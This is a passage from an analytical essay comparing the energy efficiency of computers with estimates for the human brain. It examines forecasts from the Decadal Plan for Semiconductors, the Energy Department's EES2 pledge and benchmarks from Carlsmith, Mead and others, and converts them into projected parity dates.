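or 2,500 gigaFLOPS per watt. The best measured figure by mid-2026 was KAIROS's 73, about a thirty-fourth of that. El Capitan, which led the TOP500 throughout 2025, did about 1.8 exaFLOPS on roughly 30 megawatts.

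The agencies did not show how they reached the figure. They probably extended the growth in supercomputers' speed and overlooked the growth in their power consumption. Between 2008 and 2016, the speed of the world's fastest machine rose about 90-fold, from Roadrunner's 1 petaFLOPS to the 93 petaFLOPS of China's Sunway TaihuLight, but efficiency rose only about 14-fold. The rest of the gain came from using more power, as TaihuLight drew 15 megawatts and Roadrunner 2.3. In a forecast that holds power at 20 megawatts, speed can grow only as fast as efficiency.

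From 2008 to 2016, efficiency doubled every 2.1 years. Nine more years at that pace would have taken it from 7 to about 140 gigaFLOPS per watt, enough for 2.8 exaFLOPS on 20 megawatts. The forecast would have been about 18 times too high even if the efficiency trend had continued. Progress at 64 bits stalled after 2022, which accounts for the remaining factor of about two in the error. The agencies were also optimistic about speed, because the 2008–2016 trend in speed would have reached only about 15 exaFLOPS by 2025, regardless of power use.

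The forecast looks much better for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI. Twenty thousand NVIDIA B200 chips, rated at 20 megawatts combined, have a peak speed of 45 exaFLOPS at 16 bits. That figure covers only the chips, and the TOP500 ranks machines at 64 bits. But it reflects chip makers' focus on low precision, where efficiency rose to roughly the level the agencies expected while 64-bit efficiency barely moved.

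### The Decadal Plan's millionfold goal

The chip industry set an equally large target in 2020. That October, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a consortium through which chip companies pay for university research, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, their American trade group, published the *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*. One of its goals was to discover a way of computing that would improve energy efficiency more than a millionfold. The report also asked the US government for an extra $3.4 billion a year for chip research. The full plan followed in January 2021.

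A forecast in the plan explains the size of the target. By the plan's estimate, the energy used for computing was doubling about every three years, while world energy production was growing by only about 2% a year. According to *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (Zhirnov, 2021), a set of slides by SRC's chief scientist and other engineers, computing could need more energy than the world produces by 2040. That date seems too early even on the plan's own assumptions. The slides put computing's energy use in 2018 at about 10^18 joules. Doubling every three years would raise this to 1.6×10^20 joules by 2040, about a quarter of what the world produces now.

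#### Bits switched per instruction

The plan estimates that a processor uses about 10^-17 joules to switch a bit between 0 and 1. Landauer's limit is about 3×10^-21 joules, so even an ideal switch would use only about 3,000 times less energy. A millionfold gain in efficiency therefore requires processors to switch fewer bits per instruction.

Processors have been moving in the opposite direction. For chips made between 1971 and 2019, Zhirnov compared the number of instructions executed per second with the number of bits switched per second, which he worked out from the number of transistors and how often they switch. The results lie close to the curve

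instructions per second = 0.1 × (bits switched per second)^p,

where p is about 2/3. If p were 1, instructions would rise in step with switching. At 2/3, a chip that switches 1,000 times as many bits executes only 100 times as many instructions, so each instruction takes ten times as much switching. This fits Dally's figures for the overhead in fast processors.

The interim report claims that raising p by only about 30% would make computing a million times more efficient. The formula gives a smaller gain for today's processors. At 10^12 instructions a second, roughly the speed of LineShine's LX2, a processor with p at 2/3 switches about 3×10^19 bits a second. Raising p by 30%, to 0.87, cuts that to about 10^15, or around 30,000 times fewer. A millionfold reduction requires p to be about 0.96. Zhirnov's slides later set the goal at "p~1", which would be enough.

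It is unclear whether anyone can choose p in this way, because p describes how processors have developed. According to the interim report, nobody clearly understands why p has the value it does. A new design might also change the formula's other constant, 0.1, in a way that cancels some of the gain.

#### What the plan takes from the brain

Zhirnov used the brain as evidence that a better curve exists. He combined Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second with a 1989 estimate that the brain handles about 10^19 bits per second. At that bit rate, a processor on the usual curve would execute at most a few times 10^11 instructions per second, so the brain appears to execute several hundred times as many instructions per bit. Zhirnov drew a second curve, with p = 0.91, through the points for the brain and a tiny system that runs on 10^-13 watts.

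This is weak evidence because a curve with two adjustable constants can pass exactly through any two points, so the value of 0.91 depends entirely on the estimates chosen. The two brain estimates also measure different things. Moravec worked from the retina and robot vision, while the 1989 figure came from the information involved in language, movement and the control of organs and hormones.

One of the slides also overstates the brain's efficiency by a factor of two million. It gives 10^13 MIPS per watt, but its own figures of 10^14 instructions per second and 20 watts work out to 5×10^12 *instructions* per joule, or 5 million MIPS per watt. The slide gives about 1,000 MIPS per watt for ordinary processors, so with the units corrected, the brain is about 5,000 times as efficient. If Moravec's estimate is right, the plan's target of a millionfold gain would make processors about 200 times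 as efficient as the brain, which is much harder than matching it.

The brain also inspired a separate goal for sensors. The interim report suggests that people are conscious of only about one part in 100,000 of what their senses take in, and it calls for electronics that discard as large a share of their data.

#### From the goal to a method

The Decadal Plan deliberately left open how to reach its goals. In the 2021 slides, the engineers suggested graphics chips and other specialised processors, which need fewer bit switches for the same job. They also proposed stacking transistors in three dimensions, which they expected to cut the energy needed to send a signal from one transistor to several others by at least a factor of ten. They called a new design for computing inside memory or wiring one of the best hopes, although extensive earlier work on computing in memory had brought no breakthrough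 in efficiency.

In *From Decadal Plan to actionable all-industry Roadmap*, Zhirnov (2022) announced a second document that would cover how to reach the goals and be consistent with a roadmap from the Energy Department. SRC published its own roadmap in 2023. Specialised AI chips have since raised efficiency for neural networks, but ordinary processors still execute around 10^9 instructions per joule, close to the figure in Zhirnov's slides.

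### The Energy Department's thousandfold pledge

In September 2022, the US Department of Energy launched Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), an initiative whose members promise to work towards making chips 1,000 times as efficient within 20 years. That means doubling efficiency about every two years, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The department's *Department of Energy Announces Pledges from 21 Organizations* (2022) named the first members.

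The initiative's original twenty-year deadline was 2042, but the *EES2 Pledge*, published by SLAC, the national laboratory that hosts the initiative's website, now sets it at 2040. Achieving the thousandfold gain by then would require efficiency to double every 1.8 years from 2022.

In the draft *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, Kaarsberg, Shankar and other specialists (2024) compare the roadmap's goal to President Kennedy's promise to reach the Moon. They offer 55 technologies as benchmarks for engineers to beat, warn that no single one will be enough, and state that the roadmap is not a forecast. They treat the human brain, like the dragonfly, as a source of ideas for algorithms, not as the level of efficiency to reach.

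The draft sorts the work by how soon it could produce results. In the near term, it recommends chips that use simple instructions suited to the task, as graphics chips do. After that, it recommends new devices such as tunnel transistors, which can switch on and off over a smaller range of voltage. Halving the voltage would save three-quarters of the switching energy. In the long term, it recommends that engineers design software and hardware together, from the materials up to the application.

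#### The pace so far

The EES2 pledge does not specify an operation or a precision, so whether computers are keeping up with it depends on what one measures. The table compares some gains since 2022 with the gain that doubling every two years would have produced over the same period.

| Measure | Period | Gain | Gain at the pledged pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer record, 64-bit | June 2022 to June 2026 | 1.17 times | 4 times |
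| NVIDIA chips, 16-bit peak | 2022 to 2024 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| NVIDIA chips, peak at lowest precision | 2022 to 2024 | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| AMD server racks for AI, AMD's figure | 2024 to 2026 | 4 times | 2 times |

The AMD figure comes from *AMD, NVIDIA raise bar on AI energy efficiency* (Clancy, 2026). AMD was the first company to sign the pledge, and it aims to make its racks 20 times as efficient in 2030 as in 2024, which means doubling their efficiency every 1.4 years. It expects two racks in 2030 to do the work of 570 in 2024. Since the electricity needed for that work would fall only 20-fold, each new rack would draw about 14 times as much power as an old one. AMD's calculation includes cooling inside the racks but not elsewhere in the data centre. Koomey told Clancy that the company was being transparent and was right to count whole systems.

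NVIDIA claims a larger, tenfold gain in efficiency from its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to Vera Rubin. Judging by the chips' 4-bit ratings, operations per joule increase only about twofold. The rest of the gain presumably comes from measuring a whole system on a favourable AI task, where faster memory and better software also help. Both companies' figures may be accurate for their customers, but they do not show that the energy needed for a given operation is halving every two years.

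Designers cannot keep lowering numerical precision, so the slow progress at fixed precision is a bad sign for the later years of the pledge. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents another bad sign in data up to 2025: the number of transistors on ordinary processor chips has fallen behind its old pace of doubling every two years. These data do not measure energy efficiency, and Koomey still sees room for improvement in software and in smaller switches.

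#### Can conventional chips deliver a thousandfold gain?

Whether a thousandfold gain in efficiency is possible depends heavily on the starting point. NVIDIA's 2022 H100 is rated at 2.8×10^12 operations per joule at 8 bits. A thousandfold gain would bring that to 2.8×10^15, which is 60% of Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for conventional chips at 4 bits. This may be just possible, but engineers would have to get unusually close to the limit.

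Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues are more doubtful in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026). They calculate that switching one of the most advanced transistors takes 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules), about 100 times the minimum for reliable digital logic, so better transistors alone could not cut energy use by a factor of 1,000. Because a digital multiply-accumulate involves thousands of switching events, they propose analog circuits that do the same job by moving charge a few times. Mead made much the same argument in 1990, but analog chips have so far saved much less energy than he hoped.

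They estimate that AI systems built on graphics chips use 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, which is far less efficient than the H100's rating and at least ten times Sharma's figure for 2026. A thousandfold gain would bring that down to 10 to 100 femtojoules, and the B200's 4-bit rating already works out at about 110. Much of the promised gain has therefore already happened, if it is measured from their baseline and in peak 4-bit operations.

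They also give the roadmap's targets as a hundredfold gain in the first ten years and a thousandfold gain in twenty. Doubling every two years would give only a 32-fold gain in ten years. A hundredfold gain would require doubling every 18 months in the first decade, after which doubling every three years would be enough to reach the twenty-year target.

#### The unfinished roadmap

The initiative has gained members, but its roadmap has come out later than planned. In a press kit, SLAC (2024) gave 2023 as the roadmap's publication date. The Energy Department released a draft in August 2024 and planned to begin a second version in spring 2025. In June 2025 the initiative had more than 70 members, and SLAC (2025) still promised to publish the roadmap by the end of the year. Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues presented a version as a paper, *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) R&D Roadmap.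 V1.0 for Compute*, but Mamaluy and colleagues were still citing the 2024 draft in September 2026.

The organisers then scheduled a public release for 22 September 2026, at a Stanford University event where the university was to become the hundredth member. An early notice listed the roadmap itself, but by the time registration opened, SLAC's *EES2 4th Anniversary & Pledge Signing* (2026) listed only its executive summary, along with the launch of an alliance to take over the work from the government. It is unclear whether the summary came out as planned.

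## How the choice of brain benchmark moves the date

Forecasters who agree on how quickly computers will improve can still disagree by decades about when they will match the brain, because they use different estimates of the brain's efficiency. The low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain implies 5×10^11 operations per joule, which AI systems have already passed. Hasler and Marr's estimate implies 10^19 FLOP per joule, which computers would not reach until about 2073 even if their efficiency kept doubling every two years.

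### Turning a benchmark into a date

If efficiency doubles at a steady rate, the time until computers match a benchmark is

years to parity = doubling time × log2(brain operations per joule ÷ current operations per joule).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two efficiencies. A benchmark ten times higher always adds 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years if each doubling takes two years.

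Suppose that AI systems sustain 10^12 FLOP per joule in 2026, as Sharma estimates, and that this doubles every two years. Moravec's benchmark of 5×10^12 per joule is five times higher, so computers would reach it in about 5 years. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second works out to 5×10^13 per joule for a 20-watt brain. That is 50 times the 2026 level and would take about 11 years to reach. An often-quoted figure of one exaFLOP (10^18 operations) per second is 50,000 times the 2026 level at the same wattage and would take about 31 years.

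The table does the same for other benchmarks. Its last column starts from the B200's peak 4-bit rating of 9×10^12 instead.

| Brain benchmark | Operations per joule | Parity, from sustained efficiency | Parity, from 4-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 5×10^11 | Passed | Passed |
| Olin-Ammentorp, low end | 3.5×10^12 | 2030 | Passed |
| Moravec, 1998 | 5×10^12 | 2031 | Passed |
| Olin-Ammentorp, high end | 3.5×10^13 | 2036 | 2030 |
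| Carlsmith, central | 5×10^13 | 2037 | 2031 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 5×10^14 | 2044 | 2038 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^15 | 2046 | 2040 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 5×10^15 | 2051 | 2044 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 2053 | 2046 |
| One exaFLOP on 20 watts | 5×10^16 | 2057 | 2051 |
| Hasler and Marr, 2013 | 10^19 | 2073 | 2066 |

The last four benchmarks are above 4.7×10^15 operations per joule, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for conventional chips. Peak 4-bit efficiency would reach that limit in about 2044, so the dates in those rows assume that another technology replaces conventional chips and improves at the same rate. Sustained efficiency would probably level off below the limit. If AI systems kept achieving a ninth of the 4-bit peak, as in this example, they would level off at about 5×10^14, just enough to meet Kurzweil's 2005 benchmark but not his 1999 one.

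A two-year doubling time fits the record fairly well. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, found that the 16-bit efficiency of NVIDIA's data-centre chips rose about 100-fold between 2012 and 2025, which is a doubling every two years. The more recent pace, a doubling every 2.6 years, would delay Carlsmith's central date from 2037 to 2041 and the exaFLOP date from 2057 to 2067. The choice of benchmark moves the dates more, since Carlsmith's range alone covers 27 years at a fixed pace.

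The date also depends on the starting hardware. In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) used the same formula and got about 2135. Sandberg reconstructs that forecast from the average computer of the time, which used 25 nanojoules per operation. AI systems in 2026 use about 1 picojoule per operation, so only 25 of Krauss's 40 doublings remain. At two years per doubling, the date would be about 2077.

### Why Mead's benchmark is 2,900 times Olin-Ammentorp's

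Mead and Olin-Ammentorp both counted pulses arriving at synapses, but Mead got 10^16 (10,000 trillion) per joule and Olin-Ammentorp got 3.5 to 35 trillion. The gap between Mead's figure and 3.5 trillion has three parts.

| | Mead, 1990 | Olin-Ammentorp, low end | Ratio | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^15 | 10^14 | 10 | 7 years |
| Pulses per second | 10 | 0.7 | 14 | 8 years |
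| Power | 1 watt | 20 watts | 20 | 9 years |
| Combined | 10^16 per joule | 3.5×10^12 per joule | about 2,900 | 23 years |

(Mead's rounded figure of 10^-16 joules per operation amounts to assuming one watt.)

Physiologists have measured the brain's power well enough to show that Olin-Ammentorp's figure is the better one. The brain's energy supply also limits how often neurons can fire. Sandberg calculated that neurons averaging more than 3.1 pulses per second would use more energy than the whole brain does, and thought the true limit was probably lower. Mead's ten pulses a second is therefore too high. The number of synapses is still uncertain by a factor of ten, which accounts for about seven of the 23 years.

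In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried to avoid these counts by starting from energy. On insulated nerve fibres, a pulse jumps between gaps in the insulation, and recharging the membrane after each jump takes about 5×10^-15 joules. In *Brain limits*, Merkle concluded that a 10-watt brain could manage at most 2×10^15 jumps a second. That is 2×10^14 jumps per joule, whatever the brain's total power, which puts parity in about 2041. According to Sandberg, Merkle assumed that the number of jumps roughly equals the number of synaptic operations. This assumption is the weak step, because a pulse may make many jumps on a long fibre before it reaches a synapse, and then reach thousands of synapses at once.

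### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's 2020 report is the most thorough attempt to decide which benchmark to use. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does.

- The mechanistic method, the source of the range of 10^13 to 10^17, adds up the computation needed to model neurons and synapses.
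- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method uses Landauer's principle. At about 3×10^-21 joules per bit, a 20-watt brain can erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second. If modelling each erasure takes no more than one FLOP, 7×10^21 FLOP per second would be enough.
- The communication method starts from how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

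Carlsmith trusted the mechanistic method most. He gave the functional method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and because nobody knows how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some neural-network models of retinal neurons suggested higher numbers than Moravec's, but he considered them weak evidence.

Carlsmith favoured 10^15 FLOP per second and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%. On 20 watts, a requirement of 10^21 would move parity from Carlsmith's central date of 2037 to about 2077. The true requirement could also be lower than any of these figures. It is easier to show that some amount of computing would be enough than to show that nothing less would do. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones, but acknowledged that the experts who agreed to talk may have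 leaned towards low estimates.

Later writers have mostly reused the central figure of 10^15 without adding to the evidence for it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for example, uses it as the unit to estimate how many human-like minds the world's computers could run.

#### Whose energy counts?

The benchmark can also depend on what a writer counts as the brain's energy use. In *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jesse took 1.1×10^16 FLOP per second from Carlsmith's work and estimated that the supercomputer Fugaku used almost 500 times as much energy per FLOP as a person. Jesse then argued that food captures sunlight hundreds of times less efficiently than solar panels do, which would roughly cancel the difference.

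The arithmetic is wrong. Fugaku did 4.5×10^17 FLOP per second on 30 megawatts, so even if the brain is charged with the whole body's 100 watts, the gap is about 7,000-fold. Commenters also objected to the correction for food. One wrote that blaming the brain for an inefficient gut is no fairer than blaming a processor for inefficient solar panels. That seems right for comparing the devices themselves, though Jesse's wider accounting could matter to someone comparing the total energy use of a worker and a machine.

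Another commenter thought the gap mattered little in practice, since a computer could use 10,000 times the brain's power and still cost less per hour in electricity than a minimum-wage worker. Ten thousand times 20 watts is 200 kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs $20 an hour, more than many minimum wages. The argument holds for smaller gaps, however. By Carlsmith's central figure, a computer at Sharma's sustained efficiency would need one kilowatt to match the brain, and the electricity would cost ten cents an hour.

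### Where the exaFLOP figure comes from

The claim that the brain does an exaFLOP on 20 watts is much more common than the evidence justifies. Advait Madhavan made it in a 2023 blog post for NIST, the US standards agency, titled *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*. Madhavan pointed out that the Frontier supercomputer needed a million times as much power for the same speed. *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power* (Spalding, 2026) repeated both claims, and Liang used nearly the same benchmark, 10^18 operations a second on 25 watts.

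A reader of the NIST post asked how anybody had measured the one-exaFLOP figure. Madhavan replied that it was a back-of-the-envelope estimate and cited an appendix in a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, saying the estimates there were all around 10^15 to 10^18. One exaFLOP is the top of that range, and using the bottom instead would bring parity forward from 2057 to 2037.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the roadmap at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The estimates in their appendix span a much wider range, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives as 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP per second. AI Impacts notes that some of the estimates do not look credible.

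One entry close to an exaFLOP comes from dividing each of 10^11 neurons into 10,000 compartments and allowing 1,200 FLOP per second for each compartment, for a total of 1.2×10^18 FLOP per second. But in 2016 Sandberg gave 1,200 FLOP as the amount needed to simulate one millisecond, so a real-time simulation would need 1,000 times as many, or 1.2×10^21 FLOP per second. Sandberg also mentioned a simpler model that needs 13 FLOP per millisecond. With one such model per neuron, the total falls to 1.3×10^15 FLOP per second, not counting the work of passing pulses across synapses. The choice between these two ways of simulating a neuron moves the date by about 40 years.

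The roadmap also reaches 10^18 by estimating the computation needed for a simulation that updates 10^15 connections 1,000 times a second. (The table also lists ten FLOP per entity, which would raise the total to 10^19 if it applied to every connection.) Like Kurzweil's 1999 figure, this estimate includes updates to silent connections, which make up about 999 in every 1,000 updates if each connection receives one pulse a second. An exaFLOP may therefore be a fair estimate for that kind of simulation, but it is a poor estimate of the least computation that could do the brain's work.

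Sandberg and Bostrom predicted when $1 million would buy enough computing for each level of detail, not when computers would reach a given energy efficiency. For 10^18 FLOP per second, they gave 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was too early, because $1 million that year bought about two and a half NVIDIA DGX-2 servers, which together did about 5×10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits, or 1/200 of the required speed.

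They were not very worried about exact numbers, because a tenfold increase in the computation required "only adds circa 5 years". That is reasonable if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, but the estimates in their appendix span 16 orders of magnitude, which by the same rule is about 80 years.

The two figures for the brain in the DeepSouth announcement also give very different dates. Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain* repeated only the lower one, 228 trillion synaptic operations a second. If each operation counts as one FLOP, computers would reach parity in about 2033, which is 24 years earlier than the exaFLOP figure implies.

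### AI Impacts' estimate from communication

Large computers often spend more time and energy moving information than doing arithmetic, and the brain may too. In 2015 the research group AI Impacts therefore estimated the brain's speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS). A computer's TEPS score is the number of links it follows each second while searching an enormous random network. For the brain, AI Impacts counted each pulse crossing a synapse as one link followed.

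AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 pulses a second, and so estimates the brain's performance at 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best computer of the time, IBM's Sequoia, had reached 2.3×10^13 TEPS, which is within the estimated range.

The accompanying forecast was about price. Matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015. AI Impacts guessed that the price of TEPS would fall tenfold every four years. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, concluded that the cost would fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

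Prices seem to have fallen much more slowly than that. In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 NVIDIA H100 chips set a record of 4.1×10^14 TEPS. If each chip rents for about $2 an hour, matching the lowest estimate for the brain would cost about $700 an hour, and matching the highest about $26,000. A smaller cluster would probably do better per chip, so the 2022 date may have been closer to correct than these figures suggest. For the 2029 date to hold, prices would have to fall 260-fold in three years.

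In the same record, the chips followed an estimated 7×10^7 links per joule at their rated power, compared with 9×10^11 to 3.2×10^13 for the brain. If chip efficiency doubled every two years, this gap of 13,000 to 450,000 times would close between 2053 and 2064. Olin-Ammentorp counts the same events in the brain but compares them with multiplications instead of links in a network, and estimates parity decades earlier.

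Neither comparison is quite fair. AI Impacts acknowledged that random networks are an especially hard case, and that the brain may have more short, local connections, which are easier to follow. Counting multiplications understates the brain's work, because it leaves out getting each pulse to the right place.

AI Impacts also converted its TEPS estimate to FLOP per second, using the ratio between the two on a small group of supercomputers. This gave 9×10^15 to 3.4×10^17 for the brain, though nobody had checked whether the ratio holds for brains. In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), AI Impacts put that range into a formula like the one above, with dollars in place of joules, to estimate when hardware would do as much computation as a brain for the $100 an hour that a person might earn.

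The answers ranged from 14 years earlier to 41 years later. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that computers had already matched the brain in computing per dollar of hardware, a 45% chance that they would by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would take longer. The upper end of its range required 1.3×10^11 FLOP per second per dollar. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 graphics card provides 1.1×10^11 at 16 bits and far more at 4 bits, so computers have probably reached parity per dollar. By the same brain estimates, parity in energy is still 18 to 28 years away.

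### What researchers expect now

Olin-Ammentorp's 2025 review contains the most optimistic recent forecast. It draws on a survey of 170 AI accelerators (chips and systems designed for neural networks). Most do fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, the low end of the review's range for the brain, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that level. Extending the trend, Olin-Ammentorp expects that a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic operation within the next decade.

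The formula gives similar dates, 2030 to 2036, when applied to sustained efficiency. They move to 2032 to 2038 if a synaptic operation counts as a full multiply-accumulate, or two FLOP. The forecast seems reasonable for arithmetic, as long as a single multiplication adequately represents what happens at a synapse.

In 2026, Sharma still found the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI systems in sustained use. Sharma gives no date, but if AI systems' efficiency doubled every two years, the gap would close between 2036 and 2049. Sharma's brain benchmark, 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second, is higher than Olin-Ammentorp's because it allows for computation in the branches of neurons and slower chemical signals, as well as pulses at synapses.

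Liang's benchmark of 4×10^16 operations per joule leaves a larger gap. In 2012, graphics chips fell short of it by a factor of one million to ten million. The B200's 4-bit rating still falls short by a factor of about 4,400, which would take about 24 years to close at the same pace.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, reported a gap of seven to eight orders of magnitude, the largest recent figure. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres and proposed that the brain stores information in the groups' long, repeating patterns of activity. From this model they estimated that the brain does 1.7 to 6.2×10^18 FLOP per second.

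Part of Ma and Guo's gap comes from comparing the brain with 64-bit arithmetic. Compared with the B200 at 4 bits, their estimates make the brain about 10,000 to 35,000 times more efficient. They argued that their higher estimate is plausible because it would put the brain at 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. But being below that limit shows only that an estimate is physically possible, and many much lower estimates are below it too. Their model of how the brain stores information would need independent support before it could outweigh estimates based on measured firing rates.

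### Does parity per operation matter without the brain's memory?

Even if multiplications come to use as little energy as synaptic operations, Olin-Ammentorp thinks computers will still be at a disadvantage because they have too little memory. The brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest of the 170 accelerators holds 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) adds that the brain avoids using energy to move data, because it stores and processes information in the same place.

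Sharma gives the B200's memory speed as about 8 terabytes a second, enough to fetch 1.6×10^13 4-bit connection strengths a second. If the chip uses each one only once, as a brain does when a pulse arrives, it performs 1.6×10^13 multiply-accumulates a second. At its rated power of one kilowatt, that is 1.6×10^10 per joule, less than half a percent of its 4-bit rating. Matching Olin-Ammentorp's range would then take 16 to 22 years instead of a few. The chip's actual efficiency is probably somewhat better, because a chip that is mostly idle while data loads draws less than its full power.

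Memory is also improving slowly by this measure. NVIDIA's Rubin fetches nearly three times as much data per second as the B200 but draws about twice the power, so it fetches only about 40% more data per joule.

*Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) compares storage by dividing the number of synapses by power. The brain has 5×10^12 synapses per watt, about 42,000 times as many as Intel's Loihi 2 chip, which has 1.2×10^8. The paper's figure for TrueNorth is a hundred times too low, because it lists 2.56 million synapses instead of IBM's 256 million. With that corrected, TrueNorth has far more synapses per watt than the newer Loihi 2, and the brain has about 1,300 times as many as TrueNorth.

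The usual reply is that data centres process requests in batches, and Olin-Ammentorp's own formula shows how this saves energy:

energy per token = m + k/b,

where a token is a word or part of a word, k is the energy needed to load the model from memory, b is the number of requests that share the load, and m is the energy each request adds. When b is large, the cost of loading almost disappears.

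Storing a brain-sized network of 10^14 connections at 4.7 bits each would take about 330 B200s, which draw 330 kilowatts. If each connection carried 0.7 pulses per second, the chips' peak 4-bit arithmetic rate would be enough to run about 21,000 copies at once. Each copy's share of the power would be about 16 watts, less than a brain uses.

This works only if all the copies have the same connection strengths, as when 21,000 users share one trained network. The brains of 21,000 people all differ and keep changing as they learn. Each copy would also need memory for its own current activity, and waiting to fill a batch delays the answers. These conditions are acceptable for a chatbot, but a robot that has to learn from its own experience would lose much of the saving.

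It is also unclear how much memory a computer would need to do what a person does. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's principle) estimated from memory experiments that people retain about two bits for every second they are awake. Over a lifetime that is about 1.5×10^9 bits, or 190 megabytes, roughly 300,000 times less than Olin-Ammentorp's lower figure for the brain's storage. Landauer's estimate leaves out everything a brain has from birth, while Olin-Ammentorp's counts capacity that a brain may not use. The choice of estimate affects a comparison of memory as much as the choice of operation count affects a comparison of arithmetic.
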